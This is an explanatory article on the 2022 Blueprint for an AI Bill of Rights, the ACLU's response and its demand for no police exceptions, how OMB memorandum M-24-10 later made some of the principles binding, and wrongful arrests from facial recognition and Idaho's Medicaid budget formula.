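# The ACLU's endorsement of the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

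## What the Blueprint said and why it had no legal force

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* is a white paper on protecting the public from harmful automated systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or flags benefit claims as fraud. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published it on 4 October 2022, during the Biden administration. It consists of five principles and a long technical companion on putting them into practice. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) praised the document the same day and asked the government to enforce it without exceptions for police or national security agencies. Despite its title, the Blueprint created no right that anyone could enforce in court, which makes it a useful case of what has to happen before a published principle becomes a right that a person can use.

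In a letter to Vice President Kamala Harris, the ACLU (2023) described its work as defending constitutional rights and liberties in courts, legislatures and communities. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), by contrast, advises the president on science and technology and coordinates policy among agencies. It cannot write binding rules for companies or for the rest of the government. Congress created OSTP in 1976, after President Nixon had abolished the earlier White House science advisory structure (Blevins, 2023). Its budget was about $8 million in 2023.

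### From an op-ed to a white paper

The idea became public on 8 October 2021, when OSTP's director, Eric Lander, and his deputy Alondra Nelson published the op-ed *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* in WIRED (Lander and Nelson, 2021). They argued that Americans had adopted the original Bill of Rights to guard against the powerful government they had just created, and now needed another to guard against powerful technologies. They suggested four rights: to know when and how AI influences a decision about one's civil rights, to be free from AI that nobody has carefully audited, to be free from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance, and to have meaningful recourse when an algorithm does harm.

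They also wrote that "enumerating the rights is just a first step." They suggested that the government might refuse to buy software that fails to respect the rights, require its contractors to use technology that respects them, or adopt new laws and regulations. OSTP lacked the power to take any of these steps on its own.

OSTP started a fact-finding effort the same day, as Axios reported in *White House science advisers call for an "AI Bill of Rights"* (2021). Over the following year it co-hosted six panel discussions, held two listening sessions that drew more than 300 people, and set up an email address for comments. It also issued a formal request for information on biometric technologies, which identify people or infer things about them from their faces, voices or movements. The 130 responses came from the ACLU and other civil rights groups, the facial recognition company Clearview AI,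 the hiring software company HireVue, and the International Association of Chiefs of Police. The ACLU and other organizations also met with OSTP. At the panel on criminal justice, several speakers warned that transparency alone would not produce accountability.

### Five principles and one rejected applicant

OSTP wrote the Blueprint to cover any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources and services. This includes ordinary statistical software that makes decisions or helps someone make them, even if it does not use machine learning, but excludes background infrastructure such as web hosting.

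A hiring tool, built at Amazon according to the Reuters report that OSTP cites, learned the features of a mostly male workforce and marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Software like this could rank an engineering applicant near the bottom of the list because her résumé mentions that she captained a women's chess club. She would then get a form rejection without a recruiter opening her file.

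Under the principle of **safe and effective systems**, developers should consult the people a system will affect, test it before launch in conditions close to real use, and monitor it for as long as it runs. It should perform at least as well as the human procedure it replaces. If it fails, the organization should be prepared not to deploy it. For the applicant, this would mean somebody had checked whether the tool picks good engineers at least as well as recruiters do, though she would probably never know about the check.

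The second principle concerns **algorithmic discrimination**, which OSTP says occurs when an automated system contributes to unjustified different treatment or impacts that disfavor people based on a trait such as race, sex or disability. Under this principle, developers and employers should use representative data, compare results across groups before and after launch, and look for proxies, which are data that correlate strongly enough with a protected trait to stand in for it. The word "women's", for example, lets a tool sort applicants by sex even if it never receives that information. An employer that finds a disparity between groups should document it, try to remove it, and reconsider using the tool if it cannot. It should also publish an assessment of the tool's impact whenever possible.

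**Data privacy** would limit the data the tool could use about her. Organizations should collect only the data they strictly need, ask permission in plain language, and let people see and correct their records. OSTP treats employment as a sensitive domain and calls for stricter limits there, including an ethical review before any use of data that might deny someone an opportunity. The ability to correct a record matters in hiring. In one case OSTP cites, a former employee alleged that she lost a job offer because a company had supplied false data about her job title.

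Under **notice and explanation**, the applicant would learn that software was ranking her and who was responsible for it. She should receive the reasons for the outcome with the decision or soon after, and they should reflect the factors that produced it. OSTP calls clear notice a prerequisite for the other protections. An applicant who believes a recruiter read her résumé, for example, has no reason to ask about proxies or look for an appeal.

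The last principle is **human alternatives, consideration and fallback**. People should be able to opt out of an automated system "where appropriate" and to reach a person who can review a decision and correct it. In employment, OSTP also wants a human to consider adverse decisions. The reviewer needs the authority to overturn a decision, and the employer should then enter the new decision throughout its systems and undo the effects of the old one. OSTP's examples of failure include a large corporation that let software fire workers with no human review or appeal. They also include a hospital where software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's, and doctors were afraid to override it even after she had tracked down the mistake.

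Together, these would be substantial protections, but OSTP wrote nearly all of them with the verb "should" and added qualifiers. The qualifier "where appropriate" depends on reasonable expectations in a given context, so it is unclear whether a job applicant could insist on a human screener.

### What the disclaimer took away

The Blueprint opens with a one-page legal disclaimer, in which OSTP wrote that the document is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy." Neither the public nor federal agencies have to comply with it. It does not change any statute or regulation, or direct how anyone should interpret one. OSTP also warned that companies that adopt the principles may still not satisfy existing law.

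The Blueprint states at the end that it creates no right, benefit or defense that any party can enforce against the United States, its agencies and officers, "or any other person". That last phrase includes the rejected applicant's would-be employer, so she could not enforce the Blueprint against it. She might still have a strong case under federal civil rights law, which prohibits sex discrimination in hiring, but the Blueprint would add nothing to it.

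The clause saying that the Blueprint creates no enforceable rights is routine. Presidents usually put a similar clause in executive orders, and an advisory office could not have created a right to sue even if it had left the clause out. The passages on police and security agencies are more specific to this document. OSTP stated that the principles leave agencies free to do whatever the law already allows, and it named police, intelligence and national security work. It added that applying the principles, in whole or in part, may be inappropriate where an agency uses a system to carry out its mission.

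OSTP wrote that notice might be unsuitable for law enforcement, or need adjusting, to protect "sources, methods, and other law enforcement equities" (meaning interests). It reasoned that law enforcement has to balance competing interests, and that telling people about a system may reveal sensitive information. This is plausible for a live investigation, in which a warning could help a suspect avoid detection, but much less convincing once a case reaches court. In the technical companion, OSTP complains that a defendant may not know whether the judge denying bail relied on software that labeled the defendant "high risk". It also describes a predictive policing system that put people on a watch list without explanation, and concludes that both police and the public deserve to understand how such a system works. The disclaimer does not distinguish these situations from covert investigations.

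OSTP wrote that national security and defense activities need alternative safeguards because they interest foreign adversaries and are subject to rules on classified information. It named the AI ethics principles of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which it said the Blueprint could inform "where feasible". It also noted that agencies remain subject to courts, to privacy and civil liberties oversight, and to existing policies where the Blueprint's principles do not apply. One policy it cited was Executive Order 13960 on trustworthy AI in government, but that order does not cover AI for national security or defense.

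The companion contains similar qualifications. Police may limit public consultation on a new system or keep it confidential, and people under surveillance should receive notice only as far as law enforcement and national security needs permit.

In *S.T.O.P. Expresses Concern…* (2022), released the same day as the Blueprint, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, objected that the Blueprint made surveillance abuses seem normal when the country needed broad bans on technologies such as facial recognition. Upturn, which had taken part in the consultation, read the disclaimer as suggesting "a different, softer set of rules and principles" for police and national security, as quoted by The Nexus of Privacy in *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*.

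### From white paper to statute

A white paper is the weakest instrument the federal government can use to state a principle. The others differ in who must obey them, who can enforce them and how easily a later government can remove them.

| Instrument | Who must obey | Who can enforce it | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper | Nobody | Nobody | Its publisher can withdraw or ignore it |
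| Executive order | Mainly federal officials and agencies | The president, through the executive branch | A later president can revoke it; Congress can nullify an order that rests on power it delegated |
| OMB memorandum | The federal agencies it addresses | The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), with the president's backing | OMB can rescind or replace it |
| Agency regulation | Everyone within its scope, including private companies | The agency, and sometimes individuals if the underlying statute allows | A new rulemaking, a court ruling or an act of Congress |
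| Statute | Everyone within its scope, often including agencies | Agencies and prosecutors, and individuals where the law lets them sue | Congress can repeal it; courts can strike it down as unconstitutional |

An executive order has legal force only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated (Richards, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service, 2021). Courts can review whether an order is lawful, and people can challenge what an agency does to carry it out. But *Executive Orders: Issuance, Modification, and Revocation*, also from the Congressional Research Service, notes that these orders usually affect private individuals only indirectly. Executive Order 13960, for example, requires certain agencies to follow nine principles when they use AI, but it places no duty on the company that rejected the engineer.

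An OMB memorandum also applies within the government. OMB oversees how agencies are managed and can give them detailed instructions, as it did in its 2024 guidance on AI. *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2024) says this guidance built on the Blueprint. Binding instructions can protect people in practice, even if those people cannot sue when an agency fails to follow them.

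Regulations and statutes can bind private companies. To issue a regulation, an agency needs authority from Congress and normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments, which makes regulations slow to write and slow to remove. Congress can also write a statute that lets the people affected enforce it themselves. The Privacy Act of 1974, one of OSTP's examples, lets individuals see and correct their records in many federal systems, and sue if an agency breaks the law. A court can order the agency to amend the record, or award damages if a faulty record led to a decision against them.

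Credit is a closer comparison to the engineer's case. In certain circumstances, federal statutes require lenders to notify people they turn down and to give reasons. If she had applied for a loan, she could have relied on existing law for much of what the notice principle only recommends.

### What the agencies announced that day

OSTP published the Blueprint alongside a White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), which listed measures from across the government. Few of these measures created new duties when announced.

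The firmest agency actions applied laws already in force. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had confirmed that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for denying credit, even when they rely on a complex algorithm they cannot readily interpret. The Department of Labor was stepping up enforcement of rules that require employers to report certain surveillance of workers, and it published an explanation of what the Blueprint meant for workers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department had already issued guidance on hiring algorithms and disability discrimination in May.

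Other items might lead to binding rules. The Department of Health and Human Services had proposed a regulation against discrimination by algorithms in clinical decisions. Mortgage regulators planned to propose a nondiscrimination standard for software used to value homes, and the Federal Trade Commission was exploring rules on commercial surveillance and algorithmic discrimination.

Much of the rest was advice or plans. The Department of Housing and Urban Development promised guidance on tenant screening, and the Department of Education promised recommendations on AI in schools by early 2023. The Department of Veterans Affairs had adopted an ethics framework for veterans' data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was still writing its AI risk management framework, which was voluntary for companies. Agencies were also publishing inventories of their AI systems, except classified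 and sensitive ones.

Little of this helped the rejected engineer, because the hiring guidance dealt with disability and the EEOC's other project was a multi-year effort with the Department of Labor to rethink recruitment. Tech Policy Press said in its *October 2022 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2022) that the Blueprint was neither a specific plan of action nor an explicit commitment of federal effort, although it could serve as a basis for formal policy. Alan Butler, who directed the Electronic Privacy Information Center, similarly said in EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document* (2022) that the White House had drawn up the blueprint and now had to build the framework.

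One item did involve the government's power as a buyer, the means of influence that Lander and Nelson had listed first a year earlier. The administration said, without giving a date, that it would develop new policies for how agencies buy and use AI, with the aim of preventing algorithmic discrimination.

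## What the ACLU praised and what it demanded

ReNika Moore, who directed the ACLU's Racial Justice Program, responded to the Blueprint in an ACLU press release on the day OSTP published it. Her short, three-paragraph statement opened with praise, then discussed the harms of AI, and closed with demands on the administration.

Moore began by saying that the original Bill of Rights protects people's basic liberties from the government, and that people now need another to protect them from faulty and discriminatory AI. Lander and Nelson had made the same comparison a year earlier. It makes the Blueprint sound stronger than it is, because people can ask a court to enforce the constitutional Bill of Rights but not the Blueprint. It also fits poorly with the Blueprint's exceptions for police, since much of the original Bill of Rights limits how the government may search, arrest and try people.

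Moore then commended the administration for taking a step toward AI that does not erode people's rights, and later called the Blueprint "an important step in addressing the harms of AI." She praised the document as a whole without going through its five principles, and she mentioned neither notice nor human alternatives, so her statement does not show which protections the ACLU valued most.

In her account, AI causes harm when people develop or use it without considering existing inequities, or use it for decisions it is unsuited to make. She named three results, without giving cases or figures: biased predictions that lead to wrongful arrests of Black people, jobs unfairly denied to women, and the disproportionate targeting of children of color for removal from their families. The second resembles the engineer's rejection by résumé software. The third concerns child welfare agencies, some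 of which use software to score reports of neglect and help decide whom to investigate.

State and local agencies carry out most arrests and child removals, so an instruction to federal agencies would not directly govern that work. The federal government influences state and local agencies mainly through funding and civil rights law.

Moore welcomed the steps that agencies had announced that day and urged the administration to "use all levers available", with more concrete enforcement, regulation and oversight. She said there should be "no loopholes or carve-outs" and that the government had to enforce the rights in law enforcement and national security, where in her view the harms were well documented and people's liberty was routinely at stake. She named no agency, statute or deadline. Because she addressed the administration rather than Congress, her demands depended on powers that the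 executive branch already had.

### What the ACLU had asked for earlier

The release mentions that the ACLU had already filed comments and offered recommendations to OSTP but gives no details. Two documents from 2022 fit that description, and both are far more specific than Moore's statement.

The ACLU was already lobbying OSTP on AI three months before Lander and Nelson's op-ed, when it and 26 other organizations sent the letter *Centering Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence and Technology Policy* (2021). The signatories complained that a new federal task force on AI research had no civil rights representative. They asked OSTP to help agencies work out how technology contributes to racial inequity and to devise regulations and enforcement in response.

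In an attached memo on hiring, the ACLU and seven other groups wrote that applicants seldom know enough about a hiring system to file a complaint. As of January 2021, the EEOC had reported that it had not acted on any complaint involving new hiring technologies. The groups wanted the commission to consider opening investigations without waiting for a complaint. They also wanted the Labor Department to ask federal contractors during routine audits how they select applicants.

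The ACLU (2022) submitted the comments in January 2022 in response to OSTP's request for information on biometric technologies. It argued that government agencies should not use facial recognition at all. At a minimum, it wanted a moratorium on federal use of facial recognition and other biometric technology while the systems remained biased and Congress had not authorized specific uses with safeguards. It also asked the White House to stop state and local governments from buying facial recognition with federal funds, and to support a bill by Senator Markey that would make the federal moratorium law. Moore did not ask for any legislation in October.

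In the same comments, the ACLU gave examples of the notice and human alternatives it wanted. At least 27 state unemployment agencies had contracts with ID.me, a company that checks identity by comparing a selfie with a photo on an official document, and many agencies offered no in-person option. The ACLU asked for plain-language notice of how the check works, reasons for any denial, an accessible appeal and an in-person alternative. In criminal cases, it argued that defense lawyers were entitled to know that police had used facial recognition, how often the algorithm errs, and who else was on the list of possible matches. Prosecutors rarely disclosed this information. The ACLU also said companies should have to get express consent before collecting biometric data, as Illinois law already required.

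The recommendations are probably those in *Recommendations to the Interagency Policy Committee on AI and Equity* (July 2022), a memo that the press release describes in almost the memo's own words. The memo is on the ACLU's website, but a working group of civil rights and technology organizations sent it without listing its members, so some of the proposals may not have been the ACLU's own.

The memo is the best guide to what "all levers" might have included. The group wanted OMB to issue a memorandum on how agencies buy and use AI, covering tests before and after purchase. It also wanted the Justice Department to write rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money. At a minimum, a federal agency would have to assess a technology's risk to civil and human rights before acting. The agency would ban technologies with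 a prohibited level of risk, require advance clearance and strict disclosure for high-risk ones, and require validation and checks for discrimination for moderate-risk ones. Because the rules would apply to programs that receive federal money, they could reach the local police departments and child welfare agencies behind two of Moore's three harms.

The group proposed banning technologies such as predictive policing and facial recognition in policing. It also wanted the government to notify anyone matched in a government face search and give them a way to contest a false match.

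Moore's statement was milder than these documents because applying the Blueprint's protections to police would let them keep using the systems, while a moratorium would stop that use. The ACLU (2024) still called for a federal moratorium on facial recognition by law enforcement and immigration agencies in its comments on an executive order about policing. It had also written to Vice President Harris in August 2023, when the White House was considering an executive order on AI.

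### The evidence from wrongful arrests

Facial recognition provides the best-documented support for Moore's demand that police get no exception. The software compares an image of an unknown suspect with a database and returns the faces most like it. If the culprit is not in the database, the top result may be an innocent person who looks similar. Police may then show a witness that person's photo with five "filler" photos, as the ACLU of Minnesota explains, and the witness is likely to choose the lookalike. In *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests*, an April 2026 ACLU article, Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to such lineups.

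The number of known cases has grown. In its January 2022 comments the ACLU named three Black men whom police had jailed after false matches. In 2023 the ACLU described Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested when she was eight months pregnant, as the sixth person to report such an arrest. All six were Black. Yu and Wessler listed 14 people in April 2026, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the total at 15 that June. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a lower count of at least nine documented cases as of March 2026.

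All of these counts are minimums. Six of the arrests on the April 2026 list had already happened when Moore made her statement, but some took years to become public. The ACLU's June total may also be too low, because the accompanying list of states where police had made such arrests omitted Kentucky, where a man is suing over a 2024 arrest.

As late as January 2024, the ACLU could say that every publicly known case involved a Black person. By 2026, Yu and Wessler wrote that most involved Black people and noted that police had also wrongfully arrested white people, including Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma.

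Williams's case shows how several people can rely on a false match without anyone checking it. In 2019 and 2020, someone withdrew thousands of dollars from other people's accounts at banks in Maryland. A bank investigator sent a security image to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a facial recognition search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that software had identified her, but told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her. Detectives compared the photos and thought they looked alike, but did not check whether she could have been in Maryland. She had been in Oklahoma with her family. She spent six months in jail. According to Yu and Wessler, when police applied for a warrant, they concealed from the court that they had relied on the software.

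These cases cannot show how often facial recognition leads to a wrongful arrest, because nobody has published how many searches police run or how many lead to a correct arrest. They also don't settle how much the software is to blame. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, stressed in *US Chamber RFI Response Biometric Technologies* (2022) that biometric technology had steadily improved. It was responding to the same request that the ACLU had answered in January. The ACLU maintains that testing repeatedly finds more false matches for people of color, women, and older and younger people. But even an algorithm with no racial bias would return lookalikes when the culprit is missing from the database. In the Florida case, the software gave the man police wrongly arrested a similarity score of 93 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT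 match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

The Federation of American Scientists attributes the errors as much to people as to machines. The Blueprint calls for human review, but the ACLU argued in 2024 that such review often makes matters worse, because people tend to trust a computer's output. The Williams case supports this argument, since detectives reviewed the match and agreed with it. Applying the Blueprint to police would therefore have achieved little unless the reviewer also had to look for independent evidence.

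### The government's reasons for exceptions

OSTP's main argument for treating police differently, given in the Blueprint's disclaimer, was that notice could reveal sources and methods. In the White House's *Relationship to Existing Law and Policy*, OSTP argued more broadly that exceptions might be necessary to comply with existing law, to suit the practicalities of a particular use, or to balance competing public interests. It added that law enforcement agencies might have to protect the same rights through "alternate" mechanisms. The White House's *About this Document* adds that some settings, such as school security and health diagnostics, would probably need their own guidance.

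When a live investigation justifies keeping a search secret from a suspect, police can still disclose it to the judge who decides whether to issue a warrant. Several of the known cases went wrong at the warrant stage. Robert Dillon, the man in the Florida lawsuit, lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant where the crime took place. His lawyers say police did not tell the court that an employee had called the suspect a regular customer, or that a search of license plate readers had found no trace of Dillon's car nearby.

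Alternate mechanisms also have a poor record so far. Many police departments already prohibit arrests based on a facial recognition result alone, but Yu and Wessler report that officers have made such arrests anyway. In the Kentucky lawsuit, for example, plaintiff Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges that a detective in Florence relied solely on a match to identify him as a check fraud suspect, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The complaint says the department's own policy treats a match only as a lead. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

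In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's suit. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI, and that qualified immunity, which can shield officials from being sued, did not protect the detective at this stage. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable.

Other firm limits have also come from outside police departments. A settlement with Robert Williams, one of the three men the ACLU named in January 2022, now bars Detroit police from seeking a warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. Indiana has passed a similar law, and more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using facial recognition.

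Moore's case is weaker on national security. She said the harms were well documented there too, but gave no example, and the known wrongful arrests come from ordinary criminal investigations. In its January 2022 comments, the ACLU had cited the FBI's access to hundreds of millions of driver's license photos and the spread of facial recognition at airports. These are reasons to worry about the scale of surveillance, but they are not evidence of particular errors. Classification makes such errors hard to find, so the small number of public cases is a poor measure of how common they are.

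### What the White House quoted and what others said

About two weeks after the Blueprint came out, the White House (2022) published a collection of praise from politicians, companies and advocacy groups. It quoted all of Moore's first paragraph, which contained the constitutional analogy and the commendation, but nothing after it. The collection left out the harms the ACLU had named, its call for enforcement and its objection to exceptions for police. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, had already quoted Moore's call for enforcement in law enforcement and national security.

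The White House shortened other reactions in a similar way. It quoted Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center calling the Blueprint a significant step, but left out the group's caveat that the administration also had to ensure the government's own systems met the Blueprint's goals, as The Nexus of Privacy reported. It also quoted a line from Engler (2022), *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections*, that called the Blueprint the likely signature document of Biden's approach to regulating algorithms. Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, went on to criticize the uneven progress, including on most uses of AI in law enforcement.

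The White House's page of endorsements was bound to be selective, but it included one substantial demand. Consumer Reports hoped that more federal and state agencies would adopt the recommendations, and it asked Congress to write them into law. This went further than Moore's statement, since a statute could bind private companies and outlast the administration. It was also an easier request for the White House to publish, because it left the hardest part to Congress.

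S.T.O.P. (2022), the New York privacy group that wanted bans, was more critical than the ACLU and also objected that OSTP had endorsed the use of AI in law enforcement. Its position was close to the one the ACLU took in January 2022, and the two groups differed more in their reactions to the Blueprint than in what they wanted done about facial recognition.

Business groups were divided. BSA, which represents software companies, applauded the administration's work, and the Software & Information Industry Association was pleased with its attention to safety and discrimination. The US Chamber of Commerce feared that the Blueprint would damage American competitiveness. Because the Blueprint was not binding, the Chamber was mostly concerned about what policymakers might do with it later.

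Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint*, which followed a panel discussion in December 2022, came closest to Moore on exceptions. It called the treatment of law enforcement perhaps the Blueprint's greatest limitation, and noted that this affected federal bodies such as the Capitol police, airport security and customs officers. It overstated somewhat in describing law enforcement as excluded, since OSTP had discussed police systems at length and left agencies room to depart from the principles. Brookings proposed that OSTP publish an addendum for law enforcement, but OSTP could not have made that binding either. Brookings concluded that legislation might be the only way to make the rights enforceable.

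## How some of the principles became binding, 2023–2024

Ten months after OSTP published the Blueprint, the ACLU sent Vice President Harris a letter dated 3 August 2023, *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023). The ACLU urged the White House to use the planned order to build on the Blueprint and "make these principles binding", including on police and intelligence agencies. Unlike Moore's statement of October 2022, the letter set out which powers the executive branch could use.

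In its letter, the ACLU asked the White House to order agencies to write plans for enforcing existing civil rights law against discrimination by automated tools. Congress had already empowered agencies to act against discrimination in employment, credit, housing and education, by private companies as well as public bodies. The Justice Department had used that power in 2022, when it settled a suit against Meta over algorithms that targeted housing ads in a discriminatory way. But many agencies had not made automated tools a priority. Of the letter's requests, enforcement plans would have done the most for the engineer whom résumé software rejected, because agencies could have enforced the law against the company she applied to.

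The ACLU also wanted agencies to tell companies what existing law requires and to set standards for audits, notice, appeals and opting out. Such standards are often only advice, but a company that ignores them takes a risk if the agency later investigates. Agencies could also study how companies use AI and publish the results. The EEOC, for instance, is authorized by statute to conduct technical studies of employment discrimination.

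The government's remaining option was to set conditions on the AI it buys and on the funds it gives to state and local programs. A 2020 statute already obliged OMB to write a policy on how agencies acquire and use AI, and the ACLU wanted that policy to require audits, notice, appeals and alternatives to automated systems. Of the ACLU's requests, the administration came closest to granting this one, though only for federal agencies' own AI.

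### From executive order to memorandum

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In the order's passage on civil rights, the White House listed the Blueprint among the steps it would build on and promised not to tolerate AI that disadvantages people who already lack equal opportunity. That promise gave agencies little to carry out, and the order did more through its instructions to particular officials. Biden told OMB to write minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, and told the Department of Health and Human Services to issue a plan on how states and localities use automated systems in public benefits. He left AI in national security systems (roughly, those for intelligence, military command and weapons) to a separate memorandum.

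OMB published a draft two days later, received 208 written comments, and issued the final memorandum, known as M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) explains that the memorandum rested on the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 as well as the order. The two Acts gave it a stronger legal basis than the order alone, which President Trump later revoked. One commenter doubted that OMB could make agencies stop using an AI system. OMB's reply to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), cited both Acts and the office's older authority over government information technology.

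### What agencies had to do

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by OMB director Shalanda Young, gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply the minimum practices to AI that affects rights or safety, or stop using it. The draft had set an August deadline, which many commenters thought too early.

AI was rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services. Young listed uses that agencies had to presume were rights-impacting, such as facial recognition by law enforcement, immigration risk assessments, hiring software and decisions about benefits. An agency could rebut the presumption for a particular system only with a documented risk assessment. The table matches the practices for rights-impacting AI to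 the Blueprint's principles.

| Blueprint principle | What an agency had to do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Assess the system's likely impact, test it in realistic conditions, have someone outside the development team review it, then monitor it and repeat the review at least once a year | The agency itself judged whether the benefits outweighed the risks |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Look for proxies, compare performance across demographic groups, consult affected communities and reduce harmful disparities | The duty to stop using a system applied to unlawful discrimination that the agency could not adequately reduce |
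| Data privacy | Document where the data came from, its quality and its relevance to the task | No new duty to collect less data, ask permission or let people correct records |
| Notice and explanation | Describe the system in a public inventory, tell people who interact with it, and notify anyone it harms through an adverse decision | No new duty to explain a decision; exceptions for sensitive information |
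| Human alternatives | Train operators, offer a human review of contested decisions and let people opt out | Review and opt-out only "where practicable"; no opt-out from AI used solely for criminal, fraud or cybersecurity investigations |

The binding requirements matched the Blueprint most closely on safety and discrimination, because agencies had to act on what they found. An agency was not supposed to use a system unless tests showed that it would achieve its expected benefits with its risks under control. The match was weakest on privacy, although the Privacy Act and other existing rules still applied. The duty to explain was also weak. OMB's draft strongly encouraged agencies to explain adverse decisions, and the ACLU wanted to make this mandatory. In the final version, Young told agencies to follow any existing duties to explain.

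If the engineer had applied for a job at a federal agency, the agency would have had to check the software for proxies such as the word "women's", tell her that AI had led to her rejection and, where practicable, let her appeal to a person.

Before 15 October 2024, an agency could ask OMB to extend the deadline by up to a year for a system that could not feasibly comply in time. An agency could also waive a practice if its chief AI officer assessed the particular system and found in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer then had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, certify each year that it was still valid, and publish a summary as far as law and policy allowed. These requirements make a waiver hard to hide, but the decision to grant one rests with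 an official of the agency that wants to use the system.

M-24-10 bound agencies, but Young stated that it created no rights or obligations for the public. Some commenters wanted OMB to tie agencies' budgets to compliance. OMB answered that it had several methods of oversight and saw no need to commit to that penalty in advance.

### What the ACLU won and lost

The ACLU had responded to the draft on 5 December 2023, the last day for comments, with its *Request for Comments* (2023). It supported most of the minimum practices and mainly wanted OMB to apply them more widely.

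The ACLU worried that agencies would not treat simple statistical tools as AI, and suggested stating outright that no system is too simple to count. Young put almost exactly that into the final memorandum. OMB also made waivers more public, as several commenters had asked. It did not define an "unacceptable impediment", though the ACLU had wanted it to make clear that the ordinary administrative burden of giving up a harmful system does not qualify.

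When the final version came out, the ACLU called it "an important step, but only a step". It praised the requirement that agencies presume a broad range of AI uses affect rights. It objected that exceptions for national security, intelligence and sensitive law enforcement information weakened this coverage, and that the rules did not cover state agencies, even those that received federal funds.

The clearest gap was in intelligence. Intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices, although Young encouraged them to, and the memorandum did not cover AI in any agency's national security systems. In its December comments, the ACLU had pointed out that the government was bringing AI into decisions about whom to watch, put on watchlists and target with lethal weapons. OMB said existing policies governed these uses, but the ACLU considered those policies mostly general principles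 without binding rules.

As a compromise, the ACLU had also argued that OMB could at least cover an intelligence agency's other software, since Biden's order exempted national security systems but not whole agencies. OMB replied that the Advancing American AI Act gave it no authority over the intelligence agencies, and that the order reserved national security systems for separate treatment. OMB could not override the order, but Biden could have left that exclusion out.

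The exceptions for law enforcement were narrower. Federal police agencies had to follow the minimum practices, including staff training. The Government Accountability Office had found that seven agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments began using facial recognition without requiring staff to train for it. However, agencies could leave sensitive law enforcement information out of their public inventories and delay notice during an active investigation. Young suggested that disclosure might come later, for example before a defendant's trial. This began to separate live investigations from court cases, which OSTP had not done in the Blueprint's disclaimer. The ACLU's concern was still fair, since outsiders cannot easily check a system missing from the inventory.

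Local police, who were responsible for many of the harms Moore had described, did not have to follow these requirements. The ACLU noted that Justice Department grants help pay for police facial recognition systems and license plate readers, and it asked OMB to extend the minimum practices to state and local programs that receive federal money. If OMB would not do that all at once, the ACLU suggested, chief AI officers could start by surveying how those programs use AI and issuing guidance. OMB declined because, it said, the statutes and the order concerned agencies' own AI. It only encouraged agencies to consider the minimum practices when setting grant criteria.

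### The Idaho spreadsheet

The ACLU's main example of what this left out came from Idaho's Medicaid program, which the state runs with federal money to provide health care to people in poverty. Its coverage includes services that let people with developmental disabilities live at home. Each year an assessor completes two assessments of the person, and a formula converts the results into a budget that normally caps the cost of the person's services for that year.

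In 2012, some of these budgets suddenly fell by more than 30 percent. Ritchie Eppink, a lawyer with the ACLU of Idaho, represented people who had lost money and described the case to a Senate committee in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (2023). One client's budget dropped from $52,000 to $34,000. Another, Christie Mathwig, stood to lose the 24-hour assistance she needed to survive. When Eppink asked how the state had calculated the new amounts, its lawyers refused to explain and called the system a trade secret. Thirteen people sued, and within a few weeks a federal court ordered the state to disclose the system, which was a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet that computed each budget in hidden cells.

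A state employee had used statistical software to derive the formulas, which predicted future spending from assessment results and past costs. The budgets dropped after the department reran the model and revised the formulas. None of the officials who testified could explain why the cuts were so severe for some people.

Nearly every safeguard in the Blueprint was missing. Until the lawsuit, the state had not told recipients that it used an automated system, and it gave them no reasons for the cuts. Staff had brainstormed the questions for one of the two assessments and never validated it. More than two-thirds of the records behind the formulas were wrong, incomplete, implausible or inconsistent with the agency's other systems, and one of the state's most populous regions was underrepresented. The court concluded that the formulas would never produce an adequate budget for about 15 percent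 of people.

Staff increased more than 60 percent of the automated budgets they reviewed. But the department had no written criteria for an increase, and many people needed a skilled advocate to get through the appeal. In 2016 the court ruled that the formulas were so unreliable that they arbitrarily deprived people of their budgets, violating the constitutional guarantee of due process. Eppink advocated for one side, but the court agreed with him on the main problems.

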